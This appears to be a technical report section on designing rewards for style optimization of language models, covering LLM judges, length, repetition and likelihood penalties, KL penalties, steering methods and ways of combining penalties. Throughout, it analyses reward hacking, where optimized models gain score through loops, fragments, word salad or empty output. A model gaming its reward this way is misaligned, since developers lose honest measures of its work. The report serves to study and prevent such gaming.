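A language model can judge coherence from written instructions, including distinctions that no single n-gram threshold can express, such as the difference between human hesitation and a machine loop. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) gives a judge examples of both. The judge should accept "I I I just couldn't remember" as normal hesitation, but flag a summary of Cinderella that keeps returning to her cruel father in the same words.

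A judge's verdict can be used directly as a penalty. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a judge gives a model partial credit for correct steps in a mathematics problem, which creates an incentive to repeat early steps. The judge therefore flags circular reasoning, and a flagged response loses 0.3 points if it never reaches the exact answer.

Judges take much more compute than formulas. Counting trigrams takes almost no time, and computing NLL takes one pass through a model that can be small. A judge is usually a large model that processes its instructions and the text before generating a verdict. In the Austen training described earlier, judging sixteen stories for each of 1,800 prompts would take 28,800 verdicts. A steering search with 50 trials and 100 answers per trial takes 5,000.

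Judge scores are also noisier. A trigram count and NLL under a fixed reference model are always the same for a given text, but a judge that samples its answers can score the same text differently each time. Averaging several independent scores reduces this noise, though it takes four times as many judge calls to halve it. Averaging also can't remove a judge's consistent biases, such as the differences in scale among Robertson and colleagues' three judges. If coherence scores vary as much between judges, replacing the judge could change the strength of the penalty even at the same weight.

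The weaknesses that an optimizer can exploit in a formula are at least known in advance. A developer who penalizes repeated trigrams knows that paraphrases will escape the penalty and can look for them. A judge has fewer obvious gaps, but its mistakes may become apparent only when the optimizer exploits them. For example, it might rate confident invention as sensible, as the reward model that Wang and colleagues tested did. A reasonable compromise is to compute the formulas for every text and have a judge check a sample, along with the settings that score best.

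### A six-part reward in practice

Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, combine all three kinds of penalty in one reward. Their aim was to reduce regional, ethnic and occupational prejudice in a Llama 3.1 model's answers, with a focus on forms of discrimination found in China. They trained the model with GRPO, using groups of four answers to each question. Fairness takes the place that style has in this report, and the other five parts make up a "form" score:

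| Part | Formula | Weight within form |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | probability, from a classifier, that the answer is neutral | separate |
| Relevance | similarity of the question's and answer's embeddings, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.30 |
| Length and completeness | exp(−α × distance from the target length) × C | 0.25 |
| Not copying the question | 1 − (word overlap with the question)² | 0.20 |
| Fluency | exp(−β × NLL) | 0.15 |
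| Not repeating | 1 − (repeated trigrams / all trigrams) | 0.10 |

Each part is a reward between 0 and 1, so subtracting it from 1 gives a penalty. Alpha and beta set how quickly the length and fluency rewards fall. The length reward has a single target with no tolerance around it, so every token above or below the target reduces the reward.

The factor C measures whether the answer seems finished. It depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a reference model is about the next token. Deng and Ji reason that many continuations are possible after a complete answer, so high entropy suggests a natural stopping point. They prefer this to checking for a final full stop, which the model writing the answer could add anywhere. However, many words could also follow "she bought a", so high entropy does not guarantee that the sentence is complete. Because C multiplies the length reward, an answer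 of perfect length can still lose most of that reward if C is low.

The fluency formula has no free zone, so a lower loss always earns a higher reward. If β is 0.3, for illustration, ordinary prose at 3.0 nats gets a fluency reward of 0.41 and a loop at 0.5 nats gets 0.86. After weighting, the loop gains 0.068 points for fluency. If its repetition penalty is 0.67, it loses 0.067 points for repetition, so the penalty would at most cancel the fluency bonus. The factor C may help, since the next word of a loop is easy to predict and so its entropy is low.

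The weights on form and fairness change during training. They are 1.2 and 0.6 for the first 30% of training, 1.0 each until 70%, and 0.8 and 1.4 after that. Relative to fairness, the weight on the repetition part of form falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and then to about 0.06. The repetition penalty is therefore weakest at the end of training, when the model has had the most time to learn shortcuts.

Deng and Ji report that fairness rose from 0.74 to 0.93 and relevance from 0.81 to 0.84, while fluency fell from 0.88 to 0.87. The penalties may have worked, but these figures don't show it, because Deng and Ji trained no version without the penalties, and answers of at most 64 tokens leave little room for loops. The paper is also carelessly written. It gives two different learning rates, and its introduction names only three of the reward's six parts. It is most useful as an example of how to assemble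 such a reward.

### Setting thresholds from the original model's texts

The thresholds of 160 words and 3.5 nats are only examples. Each project needs its own NLL threshold, because the right value depends on the reference model and the kind of text. In Holtzman and colleagues' table, text sampled from GPT-2's full probability distribution averaged 3.12 nats, so a typical passage would receive no penalty at a threshold of 3.5, even though the researchers describe such text as incoherent.

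A practical way to find thresholds is to measure the original model, before any optimization:

1. Have it answer a few hundred prompts of the kind that the optimizer will use.
2. Remove texts that are visibly broken.
3. Compute the length, repetition and NLL of the rest.
4. Set each threshold so that about 5% of these texts fall outside it.

With 200 texts, the length floor would be roughly the length of the tenth-shortest text, and the repetition and NLL thresholds would be roughly the tenth-highest values. To set the point at which the incoherence penalty reaches 1, one can shuffle the words of normal texts and measure their NLL, because shuffled text is about as incoherent as any text the penalty needs to detect.

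Removing the broken texts is essential because original models sometimes produce loops too. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) let models write without a set topic and found degenerate text in 6.8% of outputs, with 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. If 10% of a sample consists of loops, a repetition threshold that excludes only the most repetitive 5% will allow many of them. Ordinary prompts probably cause fewer failures, but *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case of runaway repetition in Cursor, a commercial programming tool, running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

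The penalties are meant to detect damage from the optimization, so the original model is a better standard than human text. In *Voice Under Revision*, human narratives had higher perplexity than the rewrites, so a threshold based on human text could let a model's writing get worse unnoticed. If the original model also serves as the reference model, the likelihood penalty is related to KL divergence, which measures how much the optimized and original models' probabilities differ.

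The standard should also stay fixed. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates its length penalty from the model's current correct answers to each question. An answer two standard deviations above their average length gets twice the penalty of an answer one standard deviation above it. This adapts well to questions of different difficulty, but the average moves as the model changes. If all the answers gradually become shorter, a short answer will begin to look normal, but the change would still be measurable against a threshold set from the original model's answers.

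### Terse, repetitive and strange styles

These thresholds fail when the wanted style resembles one of the defects. A 12-word haiku receives a penalty of 0.93 under a floor of 160 words. The litany receives a penalty of 0.18 for its refrain, and new nonsense verse has a high NLL because no reference model can predict its invented words. These penalties would push the optimizer back towards ordinary prose.

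The standard should then come from good examples of the form, written by people or by the original model when prompted for it. For haiku, the length band might run from 8 to 17 words. The trigram penalty is nearly useless at that length, so it makes more sense to check for repeated words or lines. NLL is also unstable when computed on only a dozen words, so averaging it over many haiku evaluates a setting more reliably.

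For a litany, one can remove the expected refrain before counting trigrams. The example above then receives no penalty, but a loop in the remaining lines is still penalized. The number of refrains needs its own limit, or the optimizer could fill the page with "good Lord, deliver us".

Nonsense verse is harder to accommodate because the reference model assigns both it and word salad low probability, so raising the NLL threshold far enough to accept one will also let in the other. Telling them apart takes a human reader, or a judge that has been given the expected form and can check whether the invented words still follow the grammar, meter and rhyme.

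## What does a penalty on distance from the original model add?

The penalties for length, repetition and incoherence each target a defect that the developer anticipated. A penalty on distance from the original model applies to any difference between how the optimized model and the original write. It can therefore discourage defects that nobody thought to measure, such as triple spaces between words, if the original model rarely produces them.

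The usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence:

KL = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))

Here x is a text, π(x) is the optimized model's probability of writing it, π₀(x) is the original model's probability, and the sum covers every possible text. KL is 0 when the two models behave identically. If the optimized model wrote only texts that make up a thousandth of the original model's output, KL would be at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The optimizer then maximizes

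J = (average S) − β × KL

where β (beta) is the number of points of style score that one nat of divergence costs. The other penalties stop at 1, but KL has no upper limit.

This penalty also protects variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without it, an optimizer does best by putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. That would be a bad result even with a perfect score, because the model would write the same thing every time. A penalty computed on one text at a time can't reflect this loss of variety, since the text may be flawless. The KL penalty accounts for it by combining the likelihood penalty, using the original model as the reference, with a bonus for varied output.

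### How the penalty changes the model's output

Korbak and colleagues give an exact formula for the best possible model under this objective. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Write the objective as one sum: J = Σ π(x) [S(x) − β log(π(x) / π₀(x))].
2. Move the score inside the logarithm: J = −β Σ π(x) log[π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(S(x)/β))].
3. The quantities π₀(x) exp(S(x)/β) don't add up to 1, so divide them by their total, Z. This gives a proper probability distribution, π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(S(x)/β) / Z.
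4. Substitute it into the objective: J = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

Z doesn't depend on the optimized model, so the optimizer can change only the last term. That term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The best model's probability for each text is therefore the original probability times exp(S/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. If the objective also includes penalties for particular defects, S minus those penalties replaces S.

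For example, suppose that ordinary texts score 0.60 and make up nearly all of the original model's output. Degraded texts score 0.95 but make up only a millionth of it. The optimum multiplies the odds of degraded text by exp(0.35/β):

| β | Multiplier | Degraded share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33 | 0.003% |
| 0.05 | 1,100 | 0.1% |
| 0.03 | 117,000 | 10% |
| 0.025 | 1.2 million | 55% |
| 0.02 | 40 million | 98% |

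At β = 0.02, degraded text outweighs ordinary text by about 40 to 1. The two are equally common when exp(0.35/β) is a million, so β = 0.35 / log(1,000,000), or about 0.025. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 does almost no harm here, but reducing it from 0.03 to 0.02 makes most of the output degraded. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse onto a few outputs, so its weight needs careful tuning.

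*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that, under the penalty, every output the original model could produce keeps some probability at the optimum. This preserves variety, but a developer who needs a guarantee against some defect has to add a separate check.

### Style, loops and length

A KL penalty also discourages the wanted style. If the example includes good imitations that score 0.90 and make up a thousandth of the original output, they reach only 2% of the optimized output at β = 0.1. At β = 0.03, they reach 95%, while degraded texts make up 0.5% instead of the 10% in the table. The optimizer can now raise the score with a smaller penalty, because imitations were a thousand times more common than degraded texts in the original output. If both had been equally rare, degraded texts would have been more common than imitations at every β. The penalty is thus most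 useful when the original model can already write in the style but seldom does. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) likewise reports that KL penalties significantly reduce reward hacking, but argues that they restrict what the model can learn.

The distance penalty is weak against loops because, as Holtzman and colleagues showed, language models give them a high probability once they have started. Suppose the original model falls into a loop in one text per thousand. If the new model always loops, starting the loop adds about 6.9 nats of distance, and continuing it adds almost nothing, because both models give the next repeated word a probability close to 1. By comparison, if word salad adds 3 nats per token, 500 tokens of it add 1,500 nats.

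The β needed to keep loops rare therefore depends on how often the original model produces them. If loops score 0.95 and have a frequency of one in a thousand, they become more common than ordinary text once β falls to about 0.05, twice the value in the table. The problem is worse for models that often produce degenerate text without any optimization. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* reports a 6.8% rate of degenerate text. At that rate, with the same scores of 0.95 and 0.60, the degenerate share would rise to 71% even at β = 0.1, so a repetition penalty is still necessary.

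The penalty also grows with the length of the text, because the KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token. Suppose a style requires a shift of 0.05 nats per token. The divergence is then 2.5 nats for a 50-token fragment and 50 nats for a 1,000-token story. At β = 0.02, the penalty lowers the fragment's score by 0.05 points and the story's by 1 point, which is the entire range of S. The optimizer can avoid most of that penalty by stopping early, unless early endings are extremely improbable under the original model.

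*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) treats the same growth with length as an advantage. It trains models to reason without answer keys and proves that if a model departs from its normal reasoning at a constant fraction of positions, its penalty grows at least in proportion to length. This discourages the model from abandoning its reasoning to make its answers agree. But a writing style also changes words throughout a text, so the penalty also grows with length when a model imitates a style.

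Dividing the divergence by the number of tokens removes this bias towards short output, but it also makes the penalty for a brief breakdown in a long text small. A burst of nonsense that adds 20 nats to the total divergence of a 1,000-token story raises the average by only 0.02 nats per token. Averaging also changes the objective, so the exact formula for the optimum no longer holds when texts differ in length.

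### A cheaper substitute for steering

When steering changes one word, it also changes the context for every later word. An optimizer that adjusts steering vectors to reduce KL has to account for both effects, and estimates of the effect on later words from sampled texts are noisy. Penalizing the length of the steering vector is much easier, but two vectors of equal length can have very different effects on the output.

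Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, propose a penalty that is nearly as simple but takes these differences into account. Their method, MISVO, intervenes at the model's last step, where a matrix W converts the final activations into a number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers, called logits, determine the tokens' probabilities. MISVO adds a vector uₜ to the activations at each position t and searches for good vectors separately for each prompt. Its penalty is a quadratic function of the vectors:

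penalty = ½ Σ uₜᵀFₜuₜ

The sum runs over positions. Fₜ is a cost matrix that makes some directions more expensive than others:

Fₜ = average of Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here p is the list of the original model's next-token probabilities, diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of those probabilities, and the average is over preceding texts. For each preceding text, the penalty is half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. The penalty is zero when every logit rises by the same amount, because the probabilities don't change.

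The substitute is accurate only for small changes. If two tokens are equally likely and steering raises one logit by 1, the quadratic cost is 0.125 nats and the true divergence is 0.111. But if a token has a probability of 0.001 and steering raises its logit by 10, the model chooses it 96% of the time. The true divergence is then 6.4 nats, while the quadratic cost is only 0.05. A strong push towards a word that the model would almost never use could therefore receive only a small penalty. Entesari and colleagues prove that their penalty's gradient matches that of the full KL divergence to first order for small vectors, and they warn that this guarantee does not extend to large interventions.

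MISVO estimates its cost matrices from the original model's own samples. All steering vectors start at zero, so the first batch of responses comes from the unsteered model. MISVO uses that batch for the estimate and keeps the matrices fixed for the rest of the search. Updating them as the model changed did not help in a comparison on one model, where the average reward was 9.26 with fixed matrices and 8.92 with fully updated ones.

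Entesari and colleagues tested four models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. A reward model scored the responses to 500 prompts from a collection of online questions. On 120 programming problems, which only the three smaller models received, the reward was the share of tests that the code passed. Each method could generate the same number of responses per prompt, 256 or 1,024, and kept the best one. MISVO had the highest average in five of the seven combinations of model and task. In a sixth, it tied for first with ordinary sampling, with both passing 73.3% of the tests. AISP, an earlier steering method, had the highest average in the seventh.

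A further comparison, on 100 prompts with the smallest model, measured the divergence too:

| Method | Best reward found | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | not measured |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |

MISVO cut the divergence by 71% compared with steering without a penalty, although its vectors were only 28% shorter. This suggests MISVO mostly found less disruptive directions. The direct KL penalty did worse on both measures, perhaps because its estimates were noisy, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The researchers measured divergence on texts the original model had written, so the figures don't include any drift that builds up as a steered model continues its own text.

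The evidence that MISVO prevents degraded text is weaker. Its repetition and coherence scores were close to those of ordinary sampling, but Entesari and colleagues report no such scores for steering without a penalty. They did not test style, and on the online questions the same reward model guided the search and produced the final scores. MISVO took about twice as long as ordinary sampling on the two models they timed and needed about three times as much memory.

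### Separate weights for the model and the score

The optimum under a KL penalty uses the original probabilities as they are and adjusts only the influence of the score. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a second exponent, so that a developer can adjust both:

π(x) ∝ π₀(x)ᵃ × exp(S(x))ᵇ

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The exponent a sets the weight of the original model, and b sets the weight of the score. With a = 1 and b = 1/β, this is the earlier optimum. With a = 2, a text that was a thousand times less probable than another becomes a million times less probable before the score has any effect. With a = 0, the original model's probabilities have no effect.

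Increasing a makes word salad less likely but loops more likely, because the output approaches the original model's single most probable text, which tends to be repetitive.

To use the formula without retraining, one samples several texts from the original model and chooses among them at random, with probability proportional to exp[(a − 1) log π₀(x) + b S(x)]. The first coefficient is a − 1 rather than a because the sampling already favors probable texts. The researchers choose a and b using a few hundred examples with known true rewards, then keep them fixed.

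Their test used multiple-choice questions and an artificial reward with adjustable accuracy. The original probabilities came from a model that answers 63.4% of the questions correctly on its own. The best a was close to zero when the reward was accurate and higher when its accuracy was middling. When the reward's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the best b was negative because the answers the reward favored were more likely to be wrong. When the researchers required b to be at least zero, performance fell to about the original model's level but didn't keep falling as the reward got worse.

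That demonstration is convincing for single-letter answers, but such answers can't loop or ramble. A style project would also need trustworthy ratings, probably from human readers, in place of the answer key. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems with full written solutions, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino combined the probabilities from four language models and averaged their logarithms over tokens to avoid a length bias.

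### Can closeness to the original model be enough?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the score is true quality plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning an error whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve would imply. However high the target for the average score, and however small the allowed KL divergence from the original model, some model meets both limits with no more true quality than the original.

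An optimizer can get around the penalty by very occasionally producing texts that are hugely overrated. Suppose that a score above t has a probability of 1/t³ in the original model, and the optimizer raises it to 10/t. With t at 1,000, these texts appear 1% of the time, add at least 10 points to the average score, and add about 0.15 nats of distance. With t at a million, they appear once in 100,000 texts and still add at least 10 points, but add only 0.0003 nats. This works because the size of the error grows faster than the distance needed to make it more common.

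Keeping the style score between 0 and 1 prevents this. A text that appears 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average, so the optimizer can't make up for a text's rarity with a larger scoring error. Pinsker's inequality implies that the average of such a score can rise by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.0003 nats allows a rise of about 0.012. The 0-to-1 limit must apply to each text's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues warn that applying a bounded function to the average of a heavy-tailed reward brings the failure back.

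Bounded scores are still open to ordinary reward hacking. Every score in the table of β values lies between 0 and 1, yet degraded text still makes up most of the output when β is too low. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty leads to unlimited true quality when errors are light-tailed, but this requires that quality has no upper limit and that errors are independent of quality. Neither condition fits a bounded style score that overrates loops because they repeat the right words.

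The two reward models they examined appeared mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Making the best one appear 1% of the time would have required a distance of 13 nats from the original model and raised the reward by only about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely to explain reward hacking in those models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

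Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove in *Sail into the Headwind* that a different kind of failure can occur even with bounded rewards. They study methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In their examples, the model has only three possible responses. A bad one appears so rarely in the data that it can win its only comparison by chance, and training then makes it more likely. Several common methods lose more than 0.15 points of true reward, on a scale of 0 to 1, with a probability of at least one in ten. For most of these methods, this holds at any penalty strength. In a second example, training worsens a model that was already the best available.

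These proofs concern preference data with random errors, so they don't apply directly to an optimizer with a fixed style score. But they show that a small divergence from the original model doesn't guarantee quality. If the original model produces a particular bad response one time in three, a model that always produces it diverges from the original by only 1.1 nats.

The original model may itself be a poor standard. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a model that has learned to imitate a trusted person and therefore gives some probability to actions the person would never take. In a style project, the trusted person would be a competent writer, who never gets stuck repeating a phrase. The paper's theoretical remedy is a more cautious imitator that withholds probability and asks for help when it is uncertain. In practice, though, a sufficiently cautious imitator might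 leave the optimizer with no acceptable output.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage from a bad score without correcting it, and notes that some recent large-scale training succeeds without the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, at the same divergence, training with an explicit penalty reaches a higher measured reward than stopping early, but not a higher true reward. On that evidence, a developer could get much of the protection by monitoring the divergence and stopping training early enough.

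Other experiments are more favorable to the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training without a safeguard usually improved only modestly on the starting model, while training with a KL penalty worked reasonably well. Penalizing large gradients worked better than the KL penalty in most cases, especially when the reward model was weak. A language model judged each answer as a whole, so the results don't show how much of either benefit came from preventing degraded text.

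## Should penalties be subtracted, multiplied or used as vetoes?

The composite objective subtracts each penalty from the style score. A developer can also multiply the style score by a factor for each defect, or reject any text with a serious defect, however stylish it is. In symbols:

- subtraction: J = S − Σ λᵢPᵢ
- product: J = S × Π(1 − Pᵢ)
- veto: J = S if every penalty is within a limit, and otherwise the text is out

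Π (capital pi) means multiplying the factors for all the defects. The looping text C, for example, has a style score of 0.93, a repetition penalty of 0.70 and an incoherence penalty of 0.15, so its product is 0.93 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.24. Here are all five invented texts, with subtraction at two different weights and the veto's limit at 0.5:

| Text | Style score S | Subtraction, weights of 1 | Subtraction, weights of 0.2 | Product | Veto |
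|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain text | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| B, good stylized text | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| C, looping text | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.24 | out |
| D, fragment | 0.90 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.16 | out |
| E, word salad | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.13 | out |

The product and the veto both pick B, the good imitation, without any weights. Subtraction picks B when every weight is 1 but C when every weight is 0.2.

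A gate is a milder kind of veto. It multiplies the style score by a factor that equals 1 for ordinary text and falls towards 0 only when a defect is serious.

### What each form costs

Subtraction lets a high style score offset a defect. At weights of 0.2, defects lower C's score by 0.17 points and B's by 0.03, but C has 0.15 points more style, just enough to make up the difference. The penalty for a defect also stays the same however bad the text already is, so a text that is half loops isn't penalized at a higher rate for looping further.

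*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* uses pure subtraction. A reward model scores each response, and the system subtracts 0.5 for every listed fault that a judge finds. The reward model's score has no fixed maximum, so a fault that raises it by more than 0.5 still increases the total. When the researchers trained a counseling model this way, the most common faults became much rarer once penalized, but persisted at low rates until the end of training. Some may have raised the score by more than the penalty, and the judge may also have missed some. The penalties still helped in creative writing, where a model trained with them for 200 steps scored 60.5 on a separate writing benchmark, compared with 54.8 for a model trained without them.

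With a product, C would score only 0.26 even if its style score were perfect. But the product also has implicit weights. A repetition penalty of 0.5 and a shortness penalty of 0.5 each halve the score, whether or not readers mind the two defects equally. A developer who minds repetition more can square the repetition factor, which lowers C from 0.24 to 0.07 and B only from 0.67 to 0.63.

With a single penalty, the product is really a subtraction in which the style score serves as the weight:

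S × (1 − P) = S − S × P

When the penalty multiplies the style score, a text that scores 0.2 can lose at most 0.2, even if it is complete nonsense. Multiplication therefore gives weak protection early in training, when few outputs have much style. It also requires scores that can't be negative, because multiplying a negative score by a small factor raises it. The reward-model scores in the previous example could be negative, so subtraction was the safer choice there.

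One advantage of multiplying is that an output earns nothing just for being free of defects. *AffectGPT-RL* multiplies its accuracy reward by a length factor to stop the model from listing emotion words at random, so a wrong answer gets zero however short it is. If it had subtracted a length penalty instead, a short wrong answer would have scored higher than a long one, and the model could have gained reward by guessing fewer words without becoming more accurate.

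Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, found a way to give a product-like score explicit weights. They trained models to change the sentiment or formality of a sentence while keeping its content, and combined the two goals in a weighted harmonic mean. With their settings, it amounts to:

reward = 1 / (0.2/style + 0.8/content)

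A rewrite that scores 0.9 for style and 0.1 for content gets a reward of 0.12. If the scores are swapped, the reward is 0.35. A low score on either measure greatly reduces the reward, but a low content score reduces it more.

A veto doesn't trade style score against penalty, so the choice of limit determines which text wins. In the five-text example, any limit from 0.10 to just under 0.70 picks B. At 0.70, C passes and wins, and below 0.10, even B is rejected. Real texts rarely leave such a wide gap between good and bad. With a limit of 0.50, a text with a repetition penalty of 0.49 keeps its full score and one with 0.51 is rejected, which rewards the optimizer for moving right up to the limit.

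A veto can also leave a training algorithm with nothing to learn from. If all sixteen stories in a GRPO group loop and the veto gives them all the same value, GRPO can't favor the story that starts looping latest. A graded penalty would still give the stories different values.

Uniform failure happens in practice. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that transcribes images of document pages. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had the model transcribe each candidate page eight times and found 6,096 pages on which all eight attempts matched in quality. On 1,215 of those pages, every attempt was poor. Rangapur and colleagues point out that changing the weights can't help when every attempt fails in the same way. A veto makes this problem more common because it treats all degrees of failure alike.

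### Combining the forms in one reward

*POLARIS*, the method for training small models to write long stories, uses subtraction, a gate and a length factor together:

reward = (quality × gate − 1.5 × repetition − 0.8 × length − 1.0 × blank) × length factor

A judge model scores quality by awarding up to 108 points for strengths and deducting up to 159 for faults. The system divides the total by 108, so quality runs from about −1.5 to 1. The length penalty applies to stories that are too short or too long for the request. The blank penalty is 1 if the output has fewer than 150 words or consists almost entirely of invisible characters, and 0 otherwise. Finally, the system limits the reward to between −2 and 2 so that one extreme story can't dominate its group.

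The gate falls linearly as the repetition penalty rises, reaching zero at 0.8. It is also zero if the output is blank or the length penalty exceeds 0.8. Repetition therefore counts twice, through the gate and through the subtracted penalty. Suppose a story of the right length has a quality of 0.6 and a repetition penalty of 0.4. The gate halves its quality to 0.3, and the subtracted penalty then takes off 0.6, so the reward is −0.3 instead of 0.6. Even perfect quality would raise the reward only to −0.1.

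The length factor is the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length, but never less than 0.15. The researchers added it because a judge that counts faults favors short stories. They had found that a dominant length penalty often destabilized training, so they chose a gentle factor. A story at half the requested length keeps 71% of its reward, and one at a quarter keeps 50%.

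However, the formula's length factor also shrinks negative totals, so an empty output can score higher than a repetitive story. A full-length story with a quality of 0.6 and a repetition penalty of 0.5 gets about −0.5. An empty output loses 1.0 for being blank and 0.8 for its length, but the length factor of 0.15 turns that −1.8 into −0.27. Applying the factor only to positive totals would remove the incentive to write nothing.

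The trained model did not exploit it. It wrote 99% of the requested length on average when asked for 1,000 to 4,000 words, the range used in training, and 72% when asked for 8,000 to 12,000. Its stories already had positive quality scores on average before training, so it probably had better ways to raise its reward than writing nothing.

The training raised the judge's average story-quality score from 18.5 to 52.1, and two human annotators preferred the trained model to the original in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. But the researchers trained each version only once and did not test the reward without its gate, penalties or length factor, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The annotators also noticed contradictory details and confusing transitions. None of the three subtracted penalties measures those, so only the judge's quality score could have discouraged them.

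### Rejecting broken text during a search

A search over steering coefficients can use a true veto because it only ranks the settings it tries, so a rejected setting can score minus infinity. GRPO averages the rewards in each group, and a single reward of minus infinity would make that average meaningless. A rejected text must therefore get a finite reward, and choosing that number is much like choosing a penalty weight.

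Aspect-Aware Activation Steering (A3S), the method that Tran and colleagues developed for rewriting a text in another author's style, begins with vetoes. It rejects an output in any of three cases:

- The output ends by repeating the passage just before it.
- The output hits the maximum length while the model still gives less than a 10% probability to stopping.
- A "collapse penalty" exceeds 5.

The collapse penalty grows as the steered model's next-token probabilities move away from the original model's. It also grows when the steered model becomes too certain of its next word. Among the outputs that pass, A3S looks for the highest value of

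J = α × length / (1 + collapse penalty)

where α is the steering coefficient. For each new text, the search starts from the average coefficient of earlier texts. If the output passes, it raises the coefficient in steps of 0.05 until an output fails, and if the output fails, it lowers the coefficient until one passes. It then refines the result. Because lowering the coefficient leads back towards the original model, the search usually has a way out when its first attempts fail. GRPO has no such dial to turn down.

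This formula uses steering strength in place of a style score, but stronger steering increases style only up to a point. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, similarity to the target author on the Style-CAV embedding peaked at 0.409 with a steering coefficient of 0.5 and fell to 0.311 at 0.9. Beyond the peak, only the vetoes and the collapse penalty keep the search from choosing a higher coefficient.

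The formula also rewards length, perhaps to keep the search from choosing a coefficient that produces a strongly steered fragment. At the same coefficient, an output twice as long can have a collapse penalty of 3 instead of 1 and still get the same score. In principle this encourages padding, but little occurred in practice. The Llama outputs averaged 78% to 88% of the source text's length across three datasets. A search over a single coefficient has little control over length, but an optimizer that could change the model's weights might exploit the bonus more.

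Searching for a coefficient for each text helped. On the Llama model, the search reached a style similarity of 0.480 and a meaning similarity to the source of 0.694. The best fixed coefficient for style, 0.5, gave 0.409 and 0.761, so the search gained style but lost some meaning. The search did better on both measures than a fixed coefficient of 0.6, which gave 0.385 and 0.689. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's text gives the peak style similarity for fixed coefficients as about 0.48, not 0.409.

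The results on a Qwen model are clearer. For A3S, replacing a fixed coefficient of 0.5 with the search raised style similarity from 0.704 to 0.756 and meaning similarity from 0.819 to 0.848. The search also improved two simpler steering methods on both measures. These comparisons test the whole search, so they don't show how much the vetoes contributed.

The vetoes also miss any defect that isn't on their list. In one of the paper's examples, a comment about a footballer's contract is rewritten as "hes SIGNIN A EXTENR PSG WONT SELL 4 EVN 100M". The target author writes carelessly, so some misspellings belong to the style, but a reader wouldn't recognize "EXTENR". The sentence doesn't loop or run on forever, so neither of the first two rules applies.

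Vetoes are also useful for choosing training examples. *IR³* (2026), a method for detecting and reducing reward hacking, splits a model's learned reward into a clean part and a part linked to hacking. One version generates several responses to a prompt and ranks them by the clean part minus a multiple of the hacking part. It then keeps the top response only if its hacking score is below a limit. The veto is necessary because the best response in a bad batch may still be bad. Discarding the batch wastes some computation but avoids training the model on a bad response.

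### When an empty page beats half a page

A penalty can make the optimizer prefer a worse text if the penalty doesn't apply to that text. The reward for OCRia-1, the document-transcription model, has 34 parts, including 12 penalties. When output is too long, Rangapur and colleagues subtract a penalty and also apply a gate to the scores for correct content. When output is too short, they use only the gate, because a subtracted penalty can give an empty page a higher reward than a page with half of the correct text.

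Subtracting a penalty can make an empty output score higher than a partial one if the penalty formula skips empty outputs because there is nothing to compare. Suppose a transcription of half a page earns 0.4 for its content and loses 0.5 for being short. Its reward is −0.1, while an empty page gets 0, so a model that can't yet transcribe whole pages would learn to write nothing. A multiplicative gate avoids this because 0.4 times any positive factor is more than 0.

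The gate in OCRia-1 is also lenient. For a page of 3,000 characters, an output half as long keeps 97% of its content credit, an output a quarter as long keeps 53%, and every output keeps at least 30%. Overlong output carries less of this risk, because a model that shortens its output to avoid a penalty will reach the right length before it reaches an empty page.

Rangapur and colleagues describe a similar problem with tables. If they penalized only tables that break off early, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving out the table, so their penalty also applies when most of the rows are missing. In a style project, a penalty for stories without an ending could likewise favor a two-sentence story that ends properly.

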